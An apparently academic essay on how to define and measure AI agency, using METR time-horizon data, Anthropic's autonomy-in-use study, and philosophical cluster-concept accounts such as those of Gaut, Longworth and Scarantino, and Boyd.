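When Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets on the science questions, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. By contrast, when models reasoned longer without a larger budget, their errors tended to be more incoherent. This may be because a model sometimes reasons for a long time when it is already confused. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps by giving the model more chance to backtrack and correct mistakes.

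### Task length and autonomy in use

Task length is the most familiar stand-in for goal complexity. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's chance of success falls to 50%. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could work on them in parallel. For the same reason, typing up a thousand forms wouldn't count as one long task.

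METR also warns that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a five-hour horizon doesn't establish how autonomous an agent is.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how much autonomy people give the company's models. In Claude Code, its programming tool, half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, when the model finished, asked a question or was stopped. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, although METR had estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic says the two figures aren't directly comparable, but concludes from them and its other data that people allow models less autonomy than the models could handle.

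Autonomy in use also changed without a new model. Claude Code's longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly instead of jumping with each release. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They were still supervising, but in a different way, so even "autonomy" may need more than one score.

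Anthropic also found that autonomy was related to goal complexity. Among customers who connect their own software to its models, people were involved in 87% of the simplest actions, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may bring harder tasks. Neither explanation requires a model with more complex goals to be inherently more independent. In Claude Code, however, the model stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

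The study also scored nearly a million actions for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Routine checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Few groups were high on both. Risk is a rough stand-in for efficacy because it reflects how much harm an action could do. The scores are therefore some evidence that autonomy and efficacy can vary separately in use. But Claude assigned both scores, and it often couldn't distinguish real actions from tests.

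### Noise and uneven progress in task length

Random measurement error can hide a real correlation. If two dimensions truly correlate at 0.8, but half the variation in each set of scores is noise, the observed correlation will be only about 0.4. Time-horizon estimates are now noisy for the most capable models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks METR (2026) was using took eight hours or longer.

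Time horizons are also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. When comparing time horizons with another dimension, it is better to correlate the models' ranks than their hours.

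METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse where success required judgement. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

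This bears on whether goal complexity and generality increase together. Long programming tasks have many steps, but a computer can check the results, which makes it easier to train models on them. A model may therefore learn to handle very complex goals in one field without becoming equally good in others. But METR found similar growth in several other fields, though from different starting points, so the two dimensions may still rise together over the years.

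### Adding tools, memory and reasoning

Developers can raise an AI system's agenticness without training a new model. Shavit and colleagues say that browsing helps with adaptability, running code helps with independent execution, and step-by-step reasoning helps with "strategic reasoning". If each addition affected only the component it helps with, developers could adjust the components almost independently.

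A single capability can affect more than one of the four components. Strategic reasoning, which isn't itself a component, presumably contributes to both goal complexity and adaptability. Browsing lets a system deal with unfamiliar requests, but it also increases environmental complexity by adding a new tool and a more complicated environment. A system that can run code can test its own work without asking a person and complete tasks it couldn't do before.

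Adding tools, memory or reasoning to a system would probably raise its scores on several of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions at once. A payment tool, for instance, increases efficacy and may also let a system finish a job with less help. Their profiles can't confirm this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools mostly scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5, but the two have different underlying models, so the tools may not explain the difference.

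A fairer test would keep one model and vary its parts. Turning browsing, code execution, memory and step-by-step reasoning on or off in every combination gives 2⁴ = 16 versions. Researchers could score each version on every dimension, then compare the eight versions with memory to the eight without, and do the same for the other parts. They could also test whether memory helps more when the system has tools.

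For a multidimensional account to work, its scores would have to be independent of one another. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, bases its autonomy ratings on an agent's code, so the ratings don't depend on how well the model performs. That is an advantage, but its definition of autonomy includes impact as well as oversight. Giving an agent a powerful tool could therefore raise its autonomy score even if a person still approved every action, and autonomy would correlate with efficacy by definition.

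Some narrower interventions have separated the dimensions quite well. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. It built better towers when encouraged and worse ones when discouraged, though nothing suggests that its underlying skill changed. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its skill would have allowed.

Hägele and colleagues also averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each science question. Averaging E answers made the results more consistent, cutting the variance to about 1/E of its original size, but left the bias unchanged. This clearly separates consistency from bias, but the method works only where someone can collect many answers before acting, so it can't be applied to an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

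### What developers choose to build

Even a strong correlation between planning and autonomy across all AI products on sale wouldn't show that one produces the other, because companies choose which systems to build. Imagine 100 possible designs, with 25 for each combination of high or low planning and high or low autonomy. Customers may see little use for a system that plans well but needs approval for every step, and may not trust one that acts independently but can't plan. If companies sell only the 25 designs that are high on both and the 25 that are low on both, planning and autonomy will be perfectly correlated among products, even though all four combinations were possible.

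Developers' choices could also hide a real link. A cautious company might require human approval for its most capable planners and let simpler programs run alone. Planning and autonomy would then look unrelated, or even opposed, although better planners could work with less help.

How researchers select systems also affects how independent the dimensions appear. The 2025 AI Agent Index required a minimum on all four of its criteria, so it excluded products that are high on one dimension and very low on another, which are the best evidence that the dimensions can vary independently. In addition, any two scores that rise every year will correlate across models from different years, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

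Comparing models of similar age and general ability would remove some of these effects. Researchers would also need scores for prototypes that companies never released, and for the same model in many customers' configurations. If unusual combinations worked well in the laboratory but never reached the market, the correlation would probably come from demand. If developers repeatedly tried and failed to build independent systems that couldn't plan, the case for a real link would be stronger.

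Switching parts on and off can't reveal every link, because some may arise in training. Ngo argues that open-ended, competitive training would reward several abilities together, which would be a link of this kind. To test for such links, researchers would need to train copies of one model differently and then measure traits they hadn't trained. Everitt and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models for goal-directedness as future work. If a model trained to measure blocks more carefully also began to ask its users fewer questions while programming, a developer couldn't safely treat effort and autonomy as separate controls.

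## Whether the lists are cluster concepts

Whether the dimensions of agency occur together also affects what kind of concept a list of them can define. There may be no single property that is enough to define agency, but a system might still be an agent by virtue of having enough of the listed features. Philosophers call this a cluster concept, and they often turn to one when ordinary definitions fail. *clusters without cluster concepts* (2022) gives the example of knowledge, which people tried to define as justified true belief, adding conditions whenever counterexamples appeared. A popular alternative since the mid-1900s is to say that several features are relevant but none is necessary or sufficient. The post calls this a mistake in the case of art, where it has been common.

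### Gaut's account of art

Longworth and Scarantino (2010), in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, set out the account that the philosopher Berys Gaut gave in 2000. A cluster concept comes with a list of features that meets four conditions:

- anything with all the features falls under the concept;
- some smaller combinations are enough too, though it may be unclear exactly which;
- no single feature is necessary;
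- anything that falls under the concept has at least one of the features.

Gaut suggests ten features for art, including beauty, the expression of emotion, intellectual challenge and a high degree of skill. Aesop's fables don't convey complex meanings, and much traditional religious art isn't intellectually challenging, but both count as art. If an artwork can lack any one of the ten features, at least eleven combinations are enough to make something art: the full list, and the ten sets that each omit one feature. In *The Cluster Account of Art Defended* (2005), Gaut concludes that nobody can define art.

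The philosopher Aaron Meskin pointed out that Gaut's four conditions are too permissive. Suppose we add an eleventh feature to the list, being made on a Thursday. All eleven features together are still sufficient for being art, as are the smaller combinations that were sufficient before, and no artwork has to be made on a Thursday. Being made on a Thursday therefore counts towards being art under Gaut's conditions.

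Longworth and Scarantino solve this with minimally sufficient sets. A set of features is minimally sufficient if it is enough by itself but stops being enough when we remove any member. A feature belongs on the list only if it is in at least one such set, which excludes Thursdays. The definition of a concept C then has this form:

C ↔ (P and Q and R) or (Q and S and T) or (Q and W) or …

Each bracket contains one minimally sufficient set. An ordinary definition has only one bracket, so every feature in it is necessary. With more than one bracket, a feature can still be necessary if it appears in all of them, as Q does here. Longworth and Scarantino therefore drop Gaut's third condition. Gaut had already made an exception to it, because every artwork must be the product of an action. Unlike Gaut, they also think a formula of this kind is a definition.

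Longworth and Scarantino's version suits agency better than Gaut's does, because most writers on AI insist that an agent must have goals. It could also explain why so many single-property definitions of agency seem partly right. Longworth and Scarantino say that rival definitions of art are appealing because each picks out some of the features that matter. Dung similarly argues for using several dimensions on the grounds that they correspond to some extent to different accounts of agency in the literature.

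### Boyd's property clusters

Gaut's conditions don't require the features to occur together. The philosopher Richard Boyd included this requirement in his theory of homeostatic property clusters, which are groups of features that tend to co-occur because some mechanism keeps them together. Biological species are the usual example. Robins resemble one another because they interbreed and share ancestors, although a particular robin may lack almost any one of the typical features.

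Boyd was answering a worry, drawn from Ian Hacking's work, that people rather than nature sort things into categories with blurred edges. A mechanism gives such a category a natural basis and explains why the features usually occur together and why there are exceptions.

It also supports predictions. A birdwatcher who recognises a robin by its song can expect it to build a robin's nest. By contrast, Gaut's account gives no reason to expect that a beautiful painting will also be intellectually challenging.

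Some philosophers reply that appealing to a mechanism doesn't eliminate convention, because people partly decide where one mechanism ends and another begins. Others keep the clusters but don't require a mechanism. Khalidi holds that the properties of a natural kind are causally structured, but that there isn't always a mechanism that keeps them in homeostasis.

### A test with weights and a threshold

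A simple formula shows how much a list leaves open. It is an invented illustration, and none of the writers on AI agency proposes it. Give each feature i a score xᵢ from 0 to 1 and a weight wᵢ, with weights that add up to 1. A system counts as an agent if its weighted total reaches a threshold t:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t

A system that scores zero on feature i can reach a total of at most 1 − wᵢ, by scoring 1 on everything else, so the feature is necessary exactly when 1 − wᵢ < t. A system that scores 1 on feature i and zero on everything else gets a total of wᵢ, so the feature is sufficient on its own when wᵢ ≥ t.

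With four features of equal weight, losing one leaves at most 0.75, and having only one gives at most 0.25. The result then depends entirely on the threshold:

| Threshold | Can a system lack a feature? | Is one feature enough? | Kind of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | yes | no | a cluster concept |
| 0.8 | no | no | every feature is necessary |
| 0.2 | yes | yes | any one feature is enough |

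The same list can therefore yield three kinds of concept. The last row also technically meets Gaut's four conditions, but only as an extreme case, because the features no longer have to combine.

The length of the list matters too. With n equal weights, the features form a cluster in the ordinary sense when

1/n < t ≤ 1 − 1/n

On a list of two equally weighted features, every threshold makes each feature either necessary or sufficient. On a list of eight, any threshold above 0.125 and up to 0.875 avoids both. A threshold of 0.8 makes every feature on a list of four necessary, but none on a list of eight. Doubling the length of a list without changing the threshold therefore makes the concept looser, even if every new feature is relevant.

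With unequal weights, a single feature can be necessary. Suppose goal-directedness has a weight of 0.4, three other features have weights of 0.2 each, and the threshold is 0.7. A system without goal-directedness can score at most 0.6, so it can't qualify. A goal-directed system also needs at least two of the other features to reach the threshold. Gaut's third condition excludes this concept, but Longworth and Scarantino would allow it because there are three different ways to qualify.

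Some cluster concepts, however, can't be represented by any choice of weights. In one such concept, planning with learning is enough for agency, and so is autonomy with efficacy, but planning with autonomy isn't enough, and neither is learning with efficacy. The first two claims imply that the four weights add up to at least 2t, but the other two imply that they add up to less than 2t.

Weighted totals resemble prototype theories in psychology, in which people classify things by how closely they match a typical example. Longworth and Scarantino object that such a theory may describe only how people recognise members of a category, not what makes something a member. It also needs a way to exclude features that are typical of artworks but irrelevant to their being art, such as having been made by someone whose surname begins with a letter of the alphabet.

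### What kind of concept each list defines

Most of the accounts of AI agency don't define a cluster concept:

| Account | What counts as an agent | Kind of concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo | no rule in the essay; a later comment asks for high scores on most criteria | open, or a cluster concept if we include the comment |
| Chan and colleagues | no rule | a comparison of more and less |
| Shavit and colleagues | no clear line | a combination that comes in degrees |
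| Dung | minimal goal-directedness | a single condition |
| Bent | three requirements | an ordinary definition |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | a goal and some influence on an environment; the rest is unclear | at least two necessary conditions |
| Chai and Railton | several capacities that work together | a cluster, perhaps with a mechanism |

Chan and colleagues write that a system with a degree of agency is to some extent an agent. Taken literally, this means that any agency above zero is enough, so a factory robot would count as an agent because it acts directly on a car body. But they deny that such robots have agency. It is better to read the list as a way to compare systems, not as a rule for deciding which ones are agents.

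Other researchers have supplied the rule in two different ways. Casper and colleagues looked for systems that showed "a combination" of the four characteristics to a significant degree, which is close to a cluster concept. For the next edition of the index, Staufer and colleagues took their criteria partly from the same source but required all four, which makes each one necessary. A product that was strong on three characteristics and very weak on the fourth might therefore have qualified for the first edition but not the second.

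Shavit and colleagues' definition reads like a conjunction, because the system has to achieve complex goals adaptably, in complex environments and with little supervision, all at once. A system that achieves complex goals only under constant supervision hasn't shown much of what the definition describes. Yet the examples in the white paper raise one component at a time, as if each contributed separately. Shavit and colleagues also say that agenticness is a property and not a category, and they reserve the phrase "agentic AI systems" for systems with a high degree of it, without saying how high.

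In Dung's account, only goal-directedness decides whether a system is an agent. The other four dimensions describe what sort of agent it is, so the account resembles a cluster concept only in having several dimensions. In the weighted test, this is equivalent to giving goal-directedness a weight of 0.6 and setting the threshold at 0.5, which makes it both necessary and sufficient. The fallback rule instead counts a system as an agent if it reaches the minimum on any dimension, which matches the lowest threshold in the example.

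Bent also separates the two tasks. The three requirements are an ordinary definition, and the five dimensions grade whatever meets it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account is harder to classify. They describe AI agents as systems that can pursue increasingly difficult goals in several domains, with growing effects on the world and little outside direction. This description covers all four of their dimensions and seems to imply that an agent needs every one. But they also profile AlphaGo, which works in a single domain, though they may count it among what they call proto-agents.

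### Chai and Railton's functional kind

Chai and Railton come closest to treating agency as a real kind. They say that their seven capacities form a connected "functional kind", meaning that the capacities work together to enable a system to do certain things, such as pursue a goal over time as circumstances change. They don't require an agent to have the full set at a high level, and they accept the sponge larva as an agent because it has a number of the capacities. They also suggest that clusters in the space of agentic profiles might correspond to different types of agent.

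They describe something that could serve as Boyd's mechanism for living things. The earliest agents had to secure what they needed to survive and reproduce. Acting helped them do this and also helped them learn. Agents with higher profiles then evolved and could solve more kinds of problems in more kinds of environments. On this account, intelligence could emerge only if the agency needed to sustain it evolved too.

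Features can work well together without often occurring together, though. The parts of a bicycle work well together, but most wheels have no pedals. Useful combinations become common only if something favours them, as natural selection does among animals. Developers and their customers do most of the selecting among AI systems.

Some links may not depend on anyone's choices, because one ability makes another possible. Bent says that a system with better memory over time can form more complex models of its environment, and that better learning helps it develop more detailed goals. Bent also says that challenging environments often require better state management, and that more complex goals often drive the development of better learning. These last two links presumably work through developers, who improve a system's memory because customers want to use it in harder settings.

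A cluster that depends on demand is still a real regularity. Smartphones combine a telephone, a camera and a touchscreen because buyers want all three, so we can safely predict that most of next year's models will too. We can be much less sure that a device an army builds for its own use will combine them. Similarly, if planning and autonomy occur together because buyers want both, a regulator can expect to find both in commercial products, but not necessarily in a laboratory prototype.

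Another possibility is that some types of agent are kinds but agency as a whole isn't. Driverless vehicles might form one cluster and coding agents another, with a different explanation for the features of each. "Agent" would then be like "vehicle", which covers both bicycles and submarines. We would learn much more from knowing a system's type than from knowing that it is an agent.

Khalidi's view requires causal structure but not always a mechanism, and Chai and Railton's list has not been shown to meet even this weaker requirement. The list does have structure. Expectation, for example, combines representation and goal-directedness, but this follows from how they define expectation, just as every uncle has a sibling or a sibling-in-law by definition. To show that the structure is causal, researchers would need evidence that improving one capacity improves another, which would take the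 same kind of experiments that could reveal a mechanism.

### Describing agency and designing a useful notion

Dung offers two ways to understand an account of agency. On the metaphysical approach, the account should capture what agency really is. On the pragmatic approach, also called conceptual engineering, it should provide a notion that helps with research and ethics, and it doesn't have to match any independent facts about agency. Dung defends the five dimensions on the grounds that they are useful and stays neutral between the two approaches.

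The neutrality depends on inferring that an account is true from the fact that it is useful. An account's truth would explain its usefulness, so the inference is reasonable when nothing else explains the usefulness equally well. But gardeners find the concept of a weed very useful because it groups together the plants they want to remove, which need not have anything else in common. Similarly, if writers choose dimensions of agency because they want to compare or regulate AI systems, we should expect the resulting list to help them do so.

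Some of Dung's six virtues also suit one approach better than the other. An account that settles whether most beings are agents is convenient, which is an advantage on the pragmatic approach. On the metaphysical approach, it is an advantage only if the facts about agency are fairly clear-cut. Longworth and Scarantino think that a good theory of art has to account for borderline cases. Dung expects some borderline cases of agency too, but not many.

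The pragmatic approach fits Dung's arguments better overall. For example, Dung assumes that artificial agents are conceivable partly because an account that excluded them would be less useful for comparing AI systems. This is a good reason to design a concept of agency that includes artificial systems, but a weaker reason to believe that such systems could really be agents.

### Agency as an index of risk

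A list designed for use might be a practical index that groups several risk factors under one name. For example, doctors estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack from age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. This index is good if it predicts heart attacks. It doesn't require the factors to be parts of one underlying property, or a patient to have any particular one.

Much of the work on governance fits this reading. Chan and colleagues chose their characteristics to anticipate harms. Shavit and colleagues say that many or all of their recommended practices would also apply under other definitions of agents and agency, which makes sense if the definition is only needed to identify systems that need care. The 2026 version of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework, published in *Nature*, is titled *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*.

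The efficacy scale looks especially like a measure of risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that efficacy depends partly on how consequential an environment is for human life and well-being. Suppose one robot rearranges rocks on an uninhabited planet and an identical robot rearranges equipment in an operating theatre. They act the same way, but by this standard the second has more efficacy. That makes sense if a hospital is using the scale to decide how careful to be, but it is odd if the scale measures how much of an agent each robot is.

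These writers also make claims that an index doesn't need. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their four dimensions "core constitutive properties" of AI agency, but a factor can predict something without constituting it, as age does with heart disease. Chan and colleagues insist that AI agency is real. An index designed purely to predict harm would probably also include how many people use a system, how secure it is and what its owner intends. The lists leave these out because they aren't features of agents, so some idea of agency must already be guiding the choice.

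The practical reading best fits these lists as tools, but it implies that systems with higher scores should cause more harm. The harms paper, the white paper and the 2025 paper with the four scales all leave this untested. Until someone tests it, the index rests on plausible arguments about each factor.

### Objections to the lists

One objection is that writers can keep adding features indefinitely. Raji and Bashir reached eight attributes, partly by treating related ideas as the same one. For instance, they counted a paper towards workflow optimisation because it said that agentic AI performs task management. Their method would also allow a ninth or tenth attribute.

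The best reply is that each feature must belong to a minimally sufficient set. To defend workflow optimisation, someone would have to describe two systems that differ only in whether they can optimise workflows, and show that only the one that can is an agent. That seems hard. It is easier for goal-directedness, because we can compare a robot that moves at random with one that moves just as much in pursuit of a goal.

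This reply needs judgements about cases that don't come from the list itself. Suppose we add "trained on a Thursday" to the four equally weighted features, give all five a weight of 0.2, and keep the threshold at 0.7. A system with three of the original features then scores 0.8 and passes if it was trained on a Thursday, but scores 0.6 and fails otherwise. We can reject the new feature only because we already know that the day of training doesn't matter.

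Each list seems to presuppose the concept it is meant to explain, because it starts from what people already call agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew their dimensions from existing definitions of agents, and Dung argues for each dimension partly on the grounds that earlier writers had connected it with agency.

A defender can reply that all definitions begin this way. We start with clear cases, propose features, and revise the features or our view of the cases when they conflict. Gaut handles disagreements about art by changing the features on the list while keeping the general form of the account. But the method works well only if people agree about enough cases, and writers on AI disagree even about a plain chatbot. Dung also sets aside ordinary people's judgements about AI where they conflict with philosophy and science, because research suggests that superficial features such as appearance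 strongly influence these judgements. This is reasonable, but it leaves fewer judgements to start from.

Boyd's approach can avoid the circle more easily. Biologists could begin with some birds that looked alike, discover what kept their features together, and then decide that a few of the original birds belonged in a different group. Researchers could do the same with AI agents if they found such a mechanism, but without one they have only the initial sample.

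Critics can also object that each writer chose features to suit a purpose. Ngo, who was looking for systems that might seek power, included scale, while Chai and Railton, who were interested in solving problems, included learning. On the practical reading this isn't a problem, since indexes for different risks should contain different factors. Someone who thinks agency is a natural kind can reply that a purpose only affects where people look, just as viruses exist whether or not doctors study them to cure diseases.

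For this answer to work, people with different purposes should tend to find the same features. The lists overlap, particularly on goals and planning, but Dung and Bent borrowed from earlier lists, so their agreement with those lists isn't independent evidence. The differences may instead mean that "agency" covers several concepts, such as a capacity to seek power and a capacity to learn by acting. If so, combining them into one cluster would be a mistake, because each might have an ordinary definition.

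### What we can infer from "this system is agentic"

Suppose a hospital manager learns that a new scheduling system is agentic. If "agentic" expresses a cluster concept, the manager can infer only that the system has one of the sufficient combinations of features. With four equally weighted features, each either fully present or absent, and a threshold of 0.7, five of the 16 possible profiles qualify, namely those with at least three features. If planning is one of the four features, it appears in four of those five profiles. If all 16 profiles were equally common, learning that the system is agentic would raise the probability that it plans from 50% to 80%. If the manager then found that it doesn't plan, the manager could infer that it has the other three features.

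If the manager found that the system plans, they could not infer anything about its other features unless they already knew that it was an agent. They can make this inference if the features form a homeostatic property cluster. A system that plans and learns will probably also act without waiting for instructions, so the hospital has a reason to check for this before connecting the system to patient records. But the inference depends on evidence that a mechanism keeps these features together, and it may fail for a system built outside the usual market.

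If "agentic" is a score on a risk index, the manager can conclude that the system needs more precautions than one with a lower score, provided the index predicts harm in hospitals. The manager can't infer that the system plans, because its score may be high for another reason, such as having permission to cancel operations without asking anyone. To choose the right precautions, the hospital would need the separate scores that make up the index.

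The manager can't infer from any of these readings alone that the system matters morally for its own sake. Dung discusses, but does not endorse, the idea that agency could give an AI system moral status even if it feels nothing. Minimal goal-directedness would be necessary, because a system that prefers nothing has no interests based on agency, but it wouldn't be enough. Long-term goals might affect whether it is wrong to destroy the system, and the ability to reflect on and endorse its interests might be what makes them count. Because each suggestion depends on a particular dimension, the word "agentic" would be of little help in settling the question, which would require looking at what the scheduling system can do.
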